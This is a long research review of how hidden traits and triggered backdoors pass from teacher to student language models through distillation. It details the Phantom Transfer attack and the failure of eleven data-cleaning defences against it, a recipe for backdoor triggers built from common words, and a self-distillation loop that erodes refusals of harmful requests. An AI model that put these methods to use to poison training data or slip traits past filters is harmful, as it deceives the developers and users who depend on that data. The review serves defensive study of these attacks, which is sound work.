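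Three models in the Pythia family were documented as having their own initialisations, but the original model's starting weights had replaced these at the first training step. Tang and colleagues confirmed this from a few rows of weights belonging to tokens that never occur in the training text. Training only shrinks these rows, and in the finished models they still pointed in the same direction as the original's. The researchers had to train replacement models. A developer who relied on documentation to pick an "unrelated" teacher could make the same mistake.

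These models continue text and don't answer questions, so the researchers adapted the owl experiment. They fine-tuned each teacher on 50 openings such as "My favorite animal is the", always followed by the same animal, and then had it continue lists of numbers. A student trained on 10,000 of these lists after filtering. They then measured the probability the student assigned to the animal's name after 50 new openings, because probabilities reveal changes that would be hard to see in a few hundred sampled answers. Control students trained on numbers from the teacher's base model, which had no added preference.

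### Whether a trait passes, and how much of it

Tang and colleagues ran each pairing with many training settings. For each pair of base models and each animal, they found the highest probability that any control student reached, and counted a run as a success only if its student exceeded that figure. To estimate how many runs would succeed by luck, they shuffled the labels on treated and control students 20,000 times. Among Pythia models that differed in both initialisation and data order, 5,010 of 26,879 runs succeeded, while 95% of the shuffles gave no more than 586 successes.

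| Teacher's and student's base models | Successful runs | Median gain among successful runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, different data order only | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different initialisation only | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, different initialisation and corpus | 37% | 2.5 |
| Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M | 18% | 1.9 |
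| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

Successes were far above chance in every row, which shows that teacher and student don't need to share an initialisation, a data order, a corpus, a size or an architecture. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, which appeared a month later, still gives a shared base model as a requirement, but these results contradict that.

A run can succeed in this sense with only a tiny effect. When both initialisation and data order differed, about four fifths of the students did no better than the best control, and half of the rest gained less than 0.8 points. The medians cover only successful runs, but Tang and colleagues also compared the strength of the effect across all runs. On average, students with their teacher's base model gained 34 points more than students whose base model differed in both initialisation and data order.

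For a preference for dogs, the median was 49.0 points within the same Pythia model, 5.6 when both initialisation and data order differed, and 2.5 between Pythia and OLMo. The table's 0.8 pools four animals, three of which transferred very weakly, so the higher 2.5 for dogs alone is not evidence that a different architecture helps.

A few students gained much more, up to 61 points in the row with the 0.8 median. The strongest results between different Pythia models often came after many passes over the same lists, which also made the students worse at predicting ordinary text. Gains in a practical training run might therefore be smaller.

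How much of a trait passes also depends on which model is the teacher. Swapping teacher and student could change the result substantially, even between models of the same size and architecture. Tang and colleagues also saw this between checkpoints of a single model. A copy of Pythia-160M saved at step 85,000 of pre-training passed a preference to later copies more strongly than to itself. So a developer who finds little transfer from a teacher to a copy of its own base model can't assume that other students are safe.

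### When the student copies probabilities

The advantage of a shared base model disappeared when students trained on soft labels. In this experiment, the teacher had acquired a preference for an animal such as the bear from about 8,000 synthetic documents that mentioned in passing how much people love it. The student then trained by on-policy distillation, continuing excerpts of ordinary text, and a filter discarded any continuation that named an animal.

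Every student of every Pythia-160M teacher had a stronger preference than its control, whether or not the student and teacher shared a base model. The researchers then tested 30 pairs of models that differed in size or family, including Qwen2.5 with Qwen3, and the student acquired the preference in 26 of them. In 13 of the 30, the student acquired more of the preference from the teacher with a different base model than from one built on its own.

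The teacher's probabilities help explain these results. Even where the text contains no animals, the teacher gives the word "bear" a higher probability than it otherwise would, and the student copies that. Tang and colleagues tested this in a version where the student learned only from the teacher's ten most likely tokens. When they excluded 43 tokens for animal names, transfer within the same model fell sharply but did not vanish, while almost none remained from Pythia-160M to Pythia-410M. Someone could have found the preference by checking the teacher's probability for "bear", though not by reading the text alone.

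### Ordinary answers that carry a preference

Most teacher models output ordinary language. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) studied whether short, useful answers can carry a preference from one model to an unrelated one. They used Alpaca, a public collection of 52,000 requests, such as to explain a term or rewrite a sentence. They instructed the teacher, either Gemma-3-12B or GPT-4.1, to be concise and to favour one of four arbitrarily chosen targets: Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom.

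A keyword filter and a language model then removed answers with any detectable link to the target. The remaining answers look like examples for training a model to be brief. For example, when asked what an API is, the pro-UK teacher replied "A software intermediary."

The researchers fine-tuned four students on these answers and asked each of them 50 variants of a question about its favourite thing of the relevant kind. With Gemma-3 as the teacher, the students named the target this often:

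| Student | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 84% | 16% | 44% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 66% | 76% | 65% | 46% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 62% | 92% | 18% | 34% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 42% | 74% | 2% | 10% |

After training on the Gemma teacher's clean answers, no student named any of the targets more than 2% of the time. After training on its answers with a hidden trait, the Gemma student averaged 52% across the four targets, less than either GPT student, though only it shared the teacher's base. A shared base did seem to matter when GPT-4.1 was the teacher. The GPT-4.1 student averaged 70%, and the others averaged between 14% and 35%. The GPT-4.1 teacher passed on almost no liking for Stalin to any student, perhaps because it refused to act as if it liked him, as Draganov and colleagues suggest.

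The strength of the effect is hard to predict. In a smaller test with 20,000 answers from the Gemma teacher, Qwen3-14B named Reagan 96% of the time but Catholicism only 12%. For the newer Gemma-4-12B, the figures were 6% and 38%. In a test with 30 public figures as targets, students acquired the preference for many of them, and larger students acquired it for more.

The attack also had the visible side effect of lowering scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. GPT-4.1 mini scored 56% after training on the Gemma teacher's clean answers but 23% to 36% after training on the biased ones. A developer without a clean dataset for comparison might blame the low score on the brevity of the answers.

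Draganov and colleagues also mixed biased answers with clean ones. For a Gemma-3 student and the Catholicism target, 2,000 biased answers among 5,000 had about the same effect as 4,000 among 10,000, so the effect depended on their share of the data, not their number. Earlier research by Alexandra Souly and colleagues had found the opposite for backdoors with a trigger, which needed only a small and nearly constant number of samples. The results probably differ because clean samples never contain the trigger, so they don't weaken the response to it, whereas here every clean answer trains the student to write like a model without the preference. Developers can therefore reduce the effect by diluting doubtful data, but only if they have enough other data that they trust.

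### Eleven ways of cleaning the data

Draganov and colleagues tried eleven defences that work on the data before training. One was a control that removed a random tenth of the answers. The others were:

- **Word counts.** Two filters removed answers containing unusually frequent words. One took ordinary Alpaca answers as its standard, and the other had a clean version of the same dataset.
- **A language model as judge.** One judge had to work out for itself what might be wrong with the data. The other, which the researchers call an oracle, knew the target and how the attack worked.
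- **Paraphrasing.** A different model, GPT-5.1-mini, rewrote every answer.
- **Outlier detection.** Four statistical methods turned each request and answer into a list of numbers and looked for suspicious clusters or extremes.
- **A trained classifier.** The researchers trained a small Gemma model on labelled examples of clean answers and of answers biased towards each of the four targets. It then discarded everything that it didn't classify as clean.

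The word filters and judges work well against cruder attacks. In a dataset with a planted trigger word, they removed every affected sample. The oracle judge also found all the affected samples in a subtler dataset about Israeli dishes. But on the Phantom Transfer data, no judge or word filter flagged more than 6% of the answers, about the same share as they wrongly flag in clean data.

After the random removal, students still named the target in 56% of answers, averaged over the four students and four targets. The figure was 52% or 53% after the word filters and the uninformed judge, 48% after the oracle judge, and 36% after paraphrasing. Draganov and colleagues describe even the best of these reductions as marginal. That seems to understate the effect of paraphrasing, which removed about a third of the effect seen after random removal. Still, 36% is far above the 0.25% measured after clean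 training.

Individual results are less reliable than these averages because training costs limited most conditions to one run. For example, the OLMo student trained on the full Stalin dataset named him 2% of the time, while the one trained on a random 90% of that dataset named him 35% of the time.

The researchers tested the other five defences only on GPT-4.1 mini. After outlier detection, the model named the targets 30% to 82% of the time. The classifier eliminated the preference for Stalin but left the other three preferences at 34% to 56%, even though it was trained on real samples of the attack, which an ordinary defender would not have.

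### Faithful paraphrases, including of insults

In Phantom Transfer, the teacher models generated both the content and the wording of their responses. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) fixed the content and left only the wording to the teacher. They used another model to write 1,000 sentences on subjects such as microscopes and software updates, then had a teacher model with a preference for a certain animal paraphrase them faithfully. A language model scored the fidelity of each paraphrase from 0 to 1, and they kept only those above 0.95. They also filtered out words associated with the animal, such as "ocean" and "swim" for dolphins.

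The teacher and student were both GPT-4.1 nano, so this experiment doesn't test transfer to a different base. After training on 10,000 paraphrases, students of the teacher that loved dolphins named the dolphin as their favourite animal 53.1% of the time, compared with 34.0% for students of a neutral teacher. For eagles, the figures were 30.1% and 18.9%. The increase was less than three percentage points for elephants and wolves, and there was no significant effect for owls, dogs or flies.

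In a second test, the teacher had to paraphrase sentences that insulted the animal it loved, such as one calling dolphins vicious bullies. The students' preference for dolphins still rose by 18.1 points over the neutral control, and the preference for eagles by 12.8. Sentences about dolphins from a neutral teacher had no significant effect, so the students weren't simply responding to frequent mentions of the animal.

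Some paraphrases did carry the teacher's attitude. A second model rechecked the paraphrases that the first had accepted and rejected about 2% or fewer. Among those rejected, Gisler and colleagues found seven that softened or reversed an insult to dolphins, such as one that turned "brutal predators" into "fierce hunters". These seven were 0.3% of the accepted paraphrases they checked, probably too few to explain the effect. But no person systematically checked the rest, and a judge that scores one sentence at a time could miss a slight bias that appears only across thousands of them.

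### Unrelated to the trait, or faintly related?

It is doubtful whether the answers in Phantom Transfer are unrelated to the trait. The oracle judge removed some answers that had passed the first filters, and a few of these sound British. A list of things people forget to bring to a party included "bin liners", and an expression of sympathy began "Oh, love, how dreadful." If enough such traces remain in the data, the students may just be learning from them.

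Several findings suggest that hints in ordinary language carry the preference. Answers to open-ended requests, where the teacher has more freedom to choose its words and examples, passed it on far better than answers to more constrained ones. After training on a dataset of 5,000 open-ended requests, the Gemma student named Catholicism more than half the time, compared with less than 20% for moderately open-ended ones. Hints in ordinary language would also explain why the preference reaches unrelated models. Draganov and colleagues suggest that different models learn many of the same associations from human text, so a phrase typical of Reagan's admirers could be associated with Reagan in all of them. A three-digit number has few such shared associations, and in the experiments with numbers on Pythia and OLMo, changing the base model removed most of the effect.

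The students also seem to acquire an attitude from ordinary language, not just a topic. GPT-4.1 named Stalin as its least favourite figure 36% of the time after training on the Gemma teacher's clean answers, but never after training on the pro-Stalin answers. Number lists can pass on the topic without the attitude. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, students of a teacher that hated cats named a cat as an animal they loved 39% of the time, compared with 42% for students of a teacher that loved cats and 8% for the original model. But students of teachers hostile to owls or the colour crimson rarely picked them as favourites.

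Other evidence suggests that missed hints don't fully explain the transfer. If a minority of revealing answers carried the preference, the oracle judge should have weakened it more than it did. Draganov and colleagues also produced answers by adding a steering vector for the target to a smaller Gemma model. They left these answers unfiltered, and many openly expressed the preference. Yet in most settings the students named the target or something similar less than 20% of the time, which the researchers found confusing. The steered model was smaller and wrote fewer answers, so the comparison isn't clean, but it suggests that open praise isn't what makes the other datasets effective.

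Two paraphrasing experiments suggest that a trait can pass through either a teacher's choice of content or its choice of words. In Phantom Transfer, a model without the teacher's preference reworded the biased teacher's answers but mostly kept their content. A list of party supplies, for example, still had the same three items, with the bin liners now called "trash bags". About two thirds of the effect survived. Gisler and colleagues instead kept the content fixed and had a biased teacher choose the words, and a preference passed that way too.

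No experiment has yet combined Gisler and colleagues' control over meaning with a change of base model. Until one does, the most plausible reading is that traits reach students in two ways. One is through model-specific quirks that mean nothing to a human reader. These can pass a trait to students that share their teacher's base, but pass only a little to students with a different base. The other is through faint associations that models share because they all learned from human writing, which account for most of what students with a different base acquire.

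### Reading the data and reading the source

Training data can't be clean in the way Thompson's source code was. Like the owl teacher's numbers, a biased teacher's answers must differ somehow from a neutral teacher's. The classifier in Phantom Transfer detected some of this difference, sorting answers into the five classes correctly 40% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The trait is therefore disguised in the data rather than absent, so strictly speaking, the third condition for a flaw like Thompson's is not met.

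The difference helps reviewers less than one might hope. A disguised bug in source code is in a particular place, and whoever finds it can delete it. In these datasets, the signal seems to be spread over thousands of answers that are unremarkable on their own. For example, a correct conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit could also have come from a neutral teacher. Draganov and colleagues couldn't identify what carried the preference, even though they had planted it themselves. However, they didn't formally test whether human reviewers would notice patterns that the automated filters missed.

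Choosing a teacher with a different base model from the student's helps a good deal when the training data is number lists, but much less when it is the kind of text developers use. Gisler and colleagues recommend keeping track of which model wrote the data and testing that model directly for unwanted traits. This makes more sense than relying on filters, but a teacher's own answers don't reliably show how much it will pass on. When Tang and colleagues moved the remarks about bears from the end of the teacher's training documents to the beginning, the teacher's preference for bears stayed about as strong, but its students acquired far less of it.

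## Ten generations of students: does the trait keep reproducing?

A student model that picks up a trait can then teach another student. Thompson's compiler copied its backdoor into each new version of itself without loss, so the hundredth generation would have been as dangerous as the first. A student model only imitates its teacher, so some of the trait might disappear with each generation.

The owl experiment stopped after one student, so it couldn't show whether the trait would keep reproducing. Xie and Hu suggested testing whether traits persist over several distillations. König, Kazmi and colleagues asked whether they might even build up, in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026). In September 2026, Vo and colleagues reported on chains of ten students.

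### Three lineages and two controls

The teacher was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, fine-tuned on 90 short exchanges. The questions ranged from "What is your favorite animal?" to "What's on your mind?", and every answer named the owl. The teacher then answered 30,000 requests to continue a list of random numbers. A filter kept only the replies that consisted of digits, spaces and simple punctuation.

A fresh copy of Qwen trained on those replies and became generation one. It answered the same kind of request, the filter removed any reply containing words, and another fresh copy trained on the remaining replies. Only the original teacher trained on text about owls.

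The researchers tested each model with 20 new questions that invited it to choose an animal, such as which species a podcast should cover. They asked each question three times and counted the answers containing "owl", "owls" or "owlet". Because an answer can mention owls without showing a preference for them, a human annotator and seven language models also checked 340 answers without seeing the keyword results. The annotator agreed with the keyword search on every answer, and a majority of the models agreed with it on all but one. The original Qwen didn't mention owls in any of 300 answers.

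One control lineage started from an ordinary copy of Qwen and ran for two generations. Another lineage lost the trait in its first student, which mentioned owls about as rarely as the original model. That student's teacher named the owl in every test answer, but it tended to reply in words when asked for numbers, so only 444 of its 30,000 replies passed the filter. The small dataset is enough to explain the loss. When Vo and colleagues trained students on 444 replies from a successful teacher, 3.9% of the answers mentioned owls, compared with 36.7% for a student trained on all of that teacher's filtered replies.

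Among eight teachers that differed only in their random seed, the share of replies that passed the filter ranged from 1.5% to 96.5%, although all eight had named the owl in every test answer. Vo and colleagues fixed the seed of one main lineage in advance and chose the other two lineages because so many of their teachers' replies passed. The results therefore describe chains that started well and don't show what would happen with a typical teacher.

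### A loss of about a tenth per step

All three lineages still mentioned owls after ten generations:

| Lineage | Teacher's replies that passed the filter | Owl answers, teacher | Generation 1 | Generation 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 0 (fixed in advance) | 65.7% | 100% | 53.3% | 20.0% |
| Seed 2 | 96.5% | 100% | 58.3% | 18.3% |
| Seed 7 | 86.7% | 100% | 55.0% | 25.0% |
| All three | | 100% | 55.6% | 21.1% |

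The biggest drop came at the first step, which is also the only one where the training data changed from sentences about owls to numbers. The nine later steps took the rate from 55.6% to 21.1%. If every step had kept the same fraction ρ of the previous rate, then

ρ⁹ = 21.1 / 55.6 = 0.38,

which makes ρ about 0.898. On average, each generation lost about a tenth of what the one before it had.

This rate of loss is not a reliable guide to longer chains, because the loss slowed down. It averaged 14% per step up to generation five and 7% after that. A curve that levels off at 23% fits the ten points slightly better than one that falls steadily to zero. For generation 20, a constant loss of a tenth per step predicts a trait rate of 7%, the slower recent loss predicts 10%, and the levelling curve predicts 23%. Ten noisy points from three chains, two of which were hand-picked, aren't enough to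 distinguish between these predictions. Vo and colleagues say the most important question is whether the trait slowly falls to zero or settles at a permanent floor.

### Measuring the trait without asking about owls

Vo and colleagues also looked for the trait in the models' activations. Let *h*(*M*, *q*) be the activations of model *M* at one layer when it reaches the end of question *q*. For each teacher, they averaged the difference *h*(teacher, *q*) − *h*(base, *q*) over 20 questions that they used only for this purpose. This gives the direction in which the owl training had moved the model. A student's score is

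**v** · [*h*(student, *q*) − *h*(base, *q*)],

where **v** is that direction scaled to length one. The score measures how far the student has moved from the base model along the teachers' direction. Vo and colleagues call this measurement an activation probe. To keep it from being circular, they scored each lineage with a direction built from the other two lineages' teachers.

The probe score fell much less than the behaviour did. At layer 24 of 28, generation one kept between 71% and 80% of the original teacher's score, and generation ten kept 56% to 58%. From generation one onwards, the score was roughly proportional to *k*^(−0.11), where *k* is the generation number, so it fell by about 7% each time *k* doubled. Vo and colleagues fitted this formula to the first seven generations, and it predicted the next three almost exactly. If the formula held, generation 100 would have 45% of the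 original teacher's score, but that is far beyond the data.

Every student had trained with Qwen's default system prompt, and the two measures gave very different results when the researchers changed it. Without the default prompt, the three generation-ten students never mentioned owls in 180 answers. With a prompt telling them they were ChatGPT, they mentioned them three times. The teachers still named the owl in 75% to 87% of their answers without the prompt. The students' probe score stayed positive for every question in every lineage, although removing the prompt cut it to about 30% of its usual size.

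This didn't develop slowly over the generations. Even the first students mentioned owls in only two of 180 answers without the default prompt.

A positive score does not prove that a model has a hidden preference for owls. Vo and colleagues built a decoy direction from two sets of questions about dolphins, and the students scored positive on it too. The lineage that died out also had positive scores under the default prompt, between 15% and 18% of its teacher's. Without the prompt, its scores and the neutral control's were close to zero.

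### Putting the owls into an untouched model

A steering test gives stronger evidence. Vo and colleagues measured the average difference between the activations of a generation-ten student and those of the original Qwen under the default prompt. They added this difference to the original Qwen's activations at layer 26 while it wrote its answers. At the highest strength that left the text usable, it mentioned owls in 21.1% of answers with the default prompt and 18.9% without any prompt. Differences from the neutral lineage and the lineage that died out produced no mentions of owls.

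So whatever the student had inherited could make an untouched copy of Qwen mention owls in the setting where the student did not. But the shift applied was large, at 93% of the typical size of the activations at that layer. At half that size, owls appeared in only 3% of answers with the prompt and 6% without it. Plausibly, the student's activations still shift in the right direction without the prompt, but too little to change its answers. The test shows that the shift can produce the behaviour, but not that it does so in the student.

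A tester who left out the system prompt would have missed the preference in all three lineages. Nief and colleagues had already found this problem after a single step of training. Testing with the prompts used in training would help, but someone who downloads a model may not know them.

The probe is little help to outsiders, because building it requires the teachers. Vo and colleagues could also build directions from the base model alone, but only because they knew they were looking for owls. The steering test is more practical because it needs only the student and its base model, but the tester still has to notice something odd in the output. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) describes a method for testers who don't know the trait. It looks for a component common to the changes in a student's weights across different training datasets.

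### When the trait is in plain sight

In the owl experiments, a filter removed everything but numbers from the training data. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) ran similar chains in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, but their training text openly showed the trait. They tried seven traits, including sycophancy, contempt for humanity, a superstitious optimism they called "lucky" and a mystical tone they called "bliss". Another model scored the answers for the trait and for coherence.

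When each generation restarted from the original model, traits usually faded or stayed about the same. With enough data, the bliss trait persisted at a nearly constant level for 20 rounds. Steady decay is therefore not inevitable in such chains, and some of the loss in Vo and colleagues' lineages may come from the narrow channel between teacher and student.

Traits rarely grew, and small changes in training could stop them from growing. When the models trained on documents, a trait grew noticeably in only 12 of 270 runs. In one chat experiment, "lucky" grew when the first model had trained on 24 examples, but almost vanished when it had trained on 26. Roe and colleagues took a run in which "lucky" had grown and repeated it ten times with new random seeds, and it didn't grow in any of the repeats. Models whose traits did grow also tended to write worse, and the one with the strongest "lucky"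 trait ended up producing little except emoji.

The exception was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers, pushing it towards one and away from the other. Roe and colleagues took the preferred answers from the latest model and the rejected ones from the original. When each round continued from the previous round's weights, traits reliably grew, in some runs to an extreme, and the text often stayed coherent. Restarting from the original model each time almost always prevented this growth. The effect of restarting is clear, although the experiments were small, with 12 test questions per trait.

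### Model collapse and the pull of the base model

Researchers had studied chains of models before, mostly because of model collapse. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) made the problem widely known. The simplest version uses normal distributions instead of language models. A researcher fits one to some data, draws a new sample of the same size from it, fits another to that sample, and repeats. Rare values often fail to appear in a sample, and the next distribution can't recover them. The spread eventually shrinks to zero, while the average drifts from its starting value.

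Xie and Hu give the corresponding result for a language model that trains only on its own output. The model eventually produces only one outcome, and the chance that it will be a given outcome equals that outcome's original probability. Random copying errors would therefore usually eliminate a rare trait but occasionally make it universal.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) object in *Position* that the literature uses eight different definitions of model collapse, and that many of the alarming results assume developers discard all earlier data after each round. They still take the loss of rare data seriously. According to *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026), adding synthetic data to the existing data can have very different results from replacing it, but even then collapse is avoided only under certain conditions.

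Vo and colleagues replaced the data in each generation but also restarted from the base model, which limits how far a chain can drift. Research on how people pass on languages offers a better guide to this design. In a chain of idealised learners who start with the same expectations and each learn from the one before, those expectations gradually replace the original message. In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) applied this theory to language models that restart from the same base model in each of ten generations.

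On this theory, the owl preference should keep falling towards the original Qwen's near-zero rate, and the apparent floor at 23% would be temporary. Biases already in the base model should grow. Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) found some evidence of this in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*. They had a small Qwen model write professional biographies and train on them for five rounds, and scored how unevenly it recognised the professions of men and women. When the model completed the openings of real biographies, this score rose from 13.2 to 19.4 if each round continued from the last round's weights, and to 17.9 if each round restarted.

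When the model wrote whole biographies from examples, the bias score after five rounds was 13.5 with the weights carried over and 18.9 without, so carrying them over didn't always make the bias worse. But by then the model that had kept its weights did no better than guessing on a general knowledge test, and its low bias score may only reflect that loss of ability.

### What could stop the decay

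The trait might persist if each generation trained on more data than the one before. Chazelle and Wang (2016), in *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning*, proved for a simple mathematical model that when each learner teaches the next, the lessons eventually teach nothing new, but that making them slightly longer each generation prevents this. Nobody has tested whether growing datasets would also preserve a hidden preference.

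Selection can also affect whether a trait persists. Guo and colleagues measured how consistently the models expressed similar meanings with similar sentence structures. Without a filter, this consistency rose for three generations and then fell. It held up when the researchers kept the 70% of passages that scored best on tests of how well they conveyed information, but not when they kept a random 70%. *The Alignment Game* (2025) argues on theoretical grounds that repeated selection can greatly change a chain of models, even if the people selecting differ only slightly in their preferences. A trait would be more likely to persist if someone kept choosing outputs that carried it.

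Fresh reinforcement in every round can strengthen a trait as well as stop its decay, as in Roe and colleagues' DPO chains. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang, 2026) gives a stranger example, in which the harmful trait wasn't there to begin with. A single model acts as both teacher and student. As the teacher, it sees a request followed by a harmless remark, such as "Excellent" or "I like Owls". As the student, it sees only the request and learns to match the teacher's probabilities. The updated model then becomes the teacher and sees the remark again, so each round shifts the model a little further.

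The researchers did this with 20 harmful requests that the original model had refused or answered safely. After repeated rounds with "Excellent", Qwen3 14B complied with 97% of the harmful requests in a standard test, up from 31%. A remark telling the model not to help did not have this effect. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suspect that "Excellent" slightly changes the first few words of an answer, where refusals usually begin, and that repetition amplifies the change. This flaw can arise without an attacker, but it doesn't reproduce by itself, because the training procedure has to supply the word every time.

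The closest match to Thompson's self-copying code would be a trait that improves its own transmission. The owl preference isn't known to do this, and it seems to affect the numbers only as a side effect. Ordinary attacks on training data don't improve their own transmission either. According to *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs* (2025), they rarely spread to a second model, because the first model seldom reproduces the planted content in the synthetic data it generates.

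A stronger trait can spread less well. Vo and colleagues gave two further teachers larger adapters, and these teachers mentioned owls in 83% and 72% of their replies to number requests. The filter removed most of those replies, and the first-generation students mentioned owls in 1.7% and 0% of their answers. Among the three main teachers, the one that mentioned owls least often in its number replies had the most replies pass the filter. A developer who drops teachers with badly formatted output would tend to keep the ones that don't mention the trait when asked for something else, and so might unintentionally select for traits that can get past a filter.

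## Backdoors with a trigger: which ones survive distillation

A teacher with a triggered backdoor could easily get past such a filter, because it behaves normally until the trigger appears. Thompson's compiler also worked this way, and it copied the attack on `login` into each new version of itself even if nobody had compiled `login` between versions. But it isn't obvious how a student model could learn to respond to a trigger that never appears in its training data.

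### Six backdoors that disappeared

In *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025) tested six backdoored versions of Meta's Llama 2 7B. The backdoors were meant to make the model comply with harmful requests when the prompt contained a trigger, such as "BadMagic", "SUDO" or "Current year: 2024". They distilled each version into a clean copy of Llama 2 7B, using the ordinary requests in Alpaca and training the student on the teacher's output probabilities.

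With the trigger present, the teachers complied with 10% to 93% of 300 harmful requests, while the students complied with 0.7% to 5.7%. Adding the trigger did not increase compliance for three of the six students.

Five of the teachers responded to their trigger less than 40% of the time, so their students had little to inherit. The sixth teacher is a better test. With "SUDO" in the prompt, it complied with 93.3% of the requests, but its student complied with only 2.0%.

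De Muri and colleagues attribute this to the triggers' rare words, which appear in only about 1% of Alpaca's requests. Attackers choose rare words so that nobody sets off the backdoor by accident, but a student then has almost no chance to learn it.

### Triggers made of common words

The researchers then built a trigger from several words that are common individually but rarely appear together. The teacher's answers look normal during distillation because the full combination almost never comes up. But each word alone slightly raises the probability the teacher assigns to the attacker's chosen response, and the student copies those probabilities.

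With Llama 3.1 8B as the teacher, Llama 3.2 3B as the student and Alpaca as the data, the student complied with 23.9% of harmful requests when the trigger was present and 1.9% when it wasn't. The teacher's rate with the trigger was 99.0%. A backdoor that made the model answer in French transferred better: the student answered in French 62.8% of the time with the trigger and 1.9% without it. The attacker doesn't have to guess the dataset exactly. The French trigger chosen for Alpaca worked 50.2% of the time on a student trained on coding tasks, but only 10.6% of the time on one trained on mathematics.

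To check their explanation, De Muri and colleagues removed every Alpaca request that contained a trigger word, then gradually put them back. The more they restored, the better the backdoor transferred. Most of the effect came from requests with just one trigger word, which are by far the most common.

Giving the student a different base model from the teacher's did not reliably stop the backdoor from passing on. A Mistral 7B student distilled from a Llama 2 7B teacher answered in French 68.6% of the time with the trigger and 3.3% of the time without it.

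### Text blocks what probabilities let through

Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, compared training on a teacher's text with training on its probabilities. Their Qwen and Gemma teachers refused harmless requests when a trigger appeared, at least 98.5% of the time. Students trained on 3,000 number sequences or on answers to 3,000 ordinary questions. One trigger followed De Muri and colleagues' recipe of common words, two were random five-digit numbers, and the fourth was "BadMagic". The table shows how often the Gemma-4B student refused with the trigger present:

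| Trigger | Before training | Number text | Number probabilities | Answer text | Answer probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common words | 1.5% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.5% | 85.5% |
| "BadMagic" | 4.0% | 3.5% | 10.5% | 2.5% | 41.5% |
| 86465 | 5.5% | 5.5% | 35.0% | 2.0% | 44.0% |
| 19152 | 5.0% | 1.5% | 16.0% | 2.5% | 46.0% |

Across all four students and all four triggers, the refusal rate was 1.7% after training on text, slightly below the original models' 2.2%, and 20.5% after training on probabilities. In the Gemma-4B results, common-word triggers transferred best when the training data was answers, and number triggers transferred better than word triggers when it was number sequences. This fits the idea that a trigger needs to resemble the training data to transfer.

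"BadMagic" reached 41.5% here, although it had failed in De Muri and colleagues' test. One possible reason is that their "BadMagic" teacher responded to the trigger only 23.3% of the time. Refusing may also be easier to pass on than complying with harmful requests. So a rare trigger does not reliably keep a backdoor from passing to a student that copies the teacher's probabilities.

The payload became less precise as it passed from teacher to student. The teachers had learned to refuse with one fixed sentence. The students also refused, but never with that exact sentence.

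Knowledge of a test did pass from teacher to student through text. Mansurov and colleagues trained a teacher on practice questions from a science exam called ARC-Challenge, then had it write number sequences. A small Qwen student scored 50.0% on the exam before training, 56.3% after training on these sequences, and 47.4% after training on sequences from a teacher that hadn't trained on the questions. The researchers suggest that broad knowledge changes a teacher's output in many places, while a backdoor changes little unless its trigger is present. They ran most conditions only once.

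### A trigger that passed through numbers

With far more data, a backdoor can pass through text too. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher model, Qwen3.5-9B, to answer in French whenever a prompt included a female name. It did so 95.5% of the time, and never for prompts with male names or no names. The teacher then wrote number sequences, and the researchers trained fresh copies of the same base model on the teacher's probabilities for about 90,000 of them.

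The students answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with female names and 0.0% of the others. For female names that the teacher hadn't trained on, the rate was 20.2%. Both the trigger and the payload had therefore passed through data that contained no names or French.

The researchers then trained a student on text alone, using 4.5 million sequences from a similar teacher. The student began to respond to female names after about 3.4 million training examples. Its response rate peaked at 17.0% and fell to 8.5% by the end of training. Mansurov and colleagues used only 3,000 sequences, so their negative result may reflect the small amount of data more than the use of text alone.

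Dubiński and colleagues made some choices that favoured transfer. In the main experiment, they kept the half of the teacher's replies most characteristic of it, and they trained adapters on only one part of the network, which they describe as unrealistic. Individual students' rates varied from 15.0% to 38.8%. They meant the experiment as a stand-in for harder cases such as secret loyalties, in which a model covertly serves a particular person or group.

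A female name may also be an easier trigger to pass on than a nonsense word, because the base model presumably already distinguishes female names from male ones. *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (2026) reports a similar contrast in image classifiers. Artificial triggers worked almost perfectly on the teachers but hardly ever on students distilled with clean images, whereas a backdoor tied to features of ordinary images passed to the students.

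### When the behaviour passes without its trigger

In a small experiment, two researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B to talk about owls when a prompt began with "mango". This teacher model then answered ordinary requests without the trigger, and the researchers removed any answer that mentioned mangos or owls, or used related words such as "nocturnal". They trained four student models on the remaining answers and asked each one for its favourite animal.

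The students named the owl more often than control students did, even without "mango" in the prompt. Adding "mango" seemed to lower the rate. A weak form of the payload had passed to the students without the trigger.

Losing the trigger would make a backdoor much easier to find. Testers can't try every word that might set off a hidden behaviour, but if the behaviour is always on, ordinary questions can reveal it. A developer who suspected a model had a backdoor could train a student on its answers, then examine the student. The student would need the same base model as the suspected model, and the developer would need some idea of which behaviours to look for.

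The evidence for such a test is thin. The experiment covered one base model, one trigger and four students. The owl rate also rose and fell with unrelated words, and dropped sharply with "coconut". More importantly, some of the teacher's answers that the filter removed mentioned owls openly without the trigger. The teacher may simply have acquired a general preference for owls and passed that on, as in the original owl experiment.

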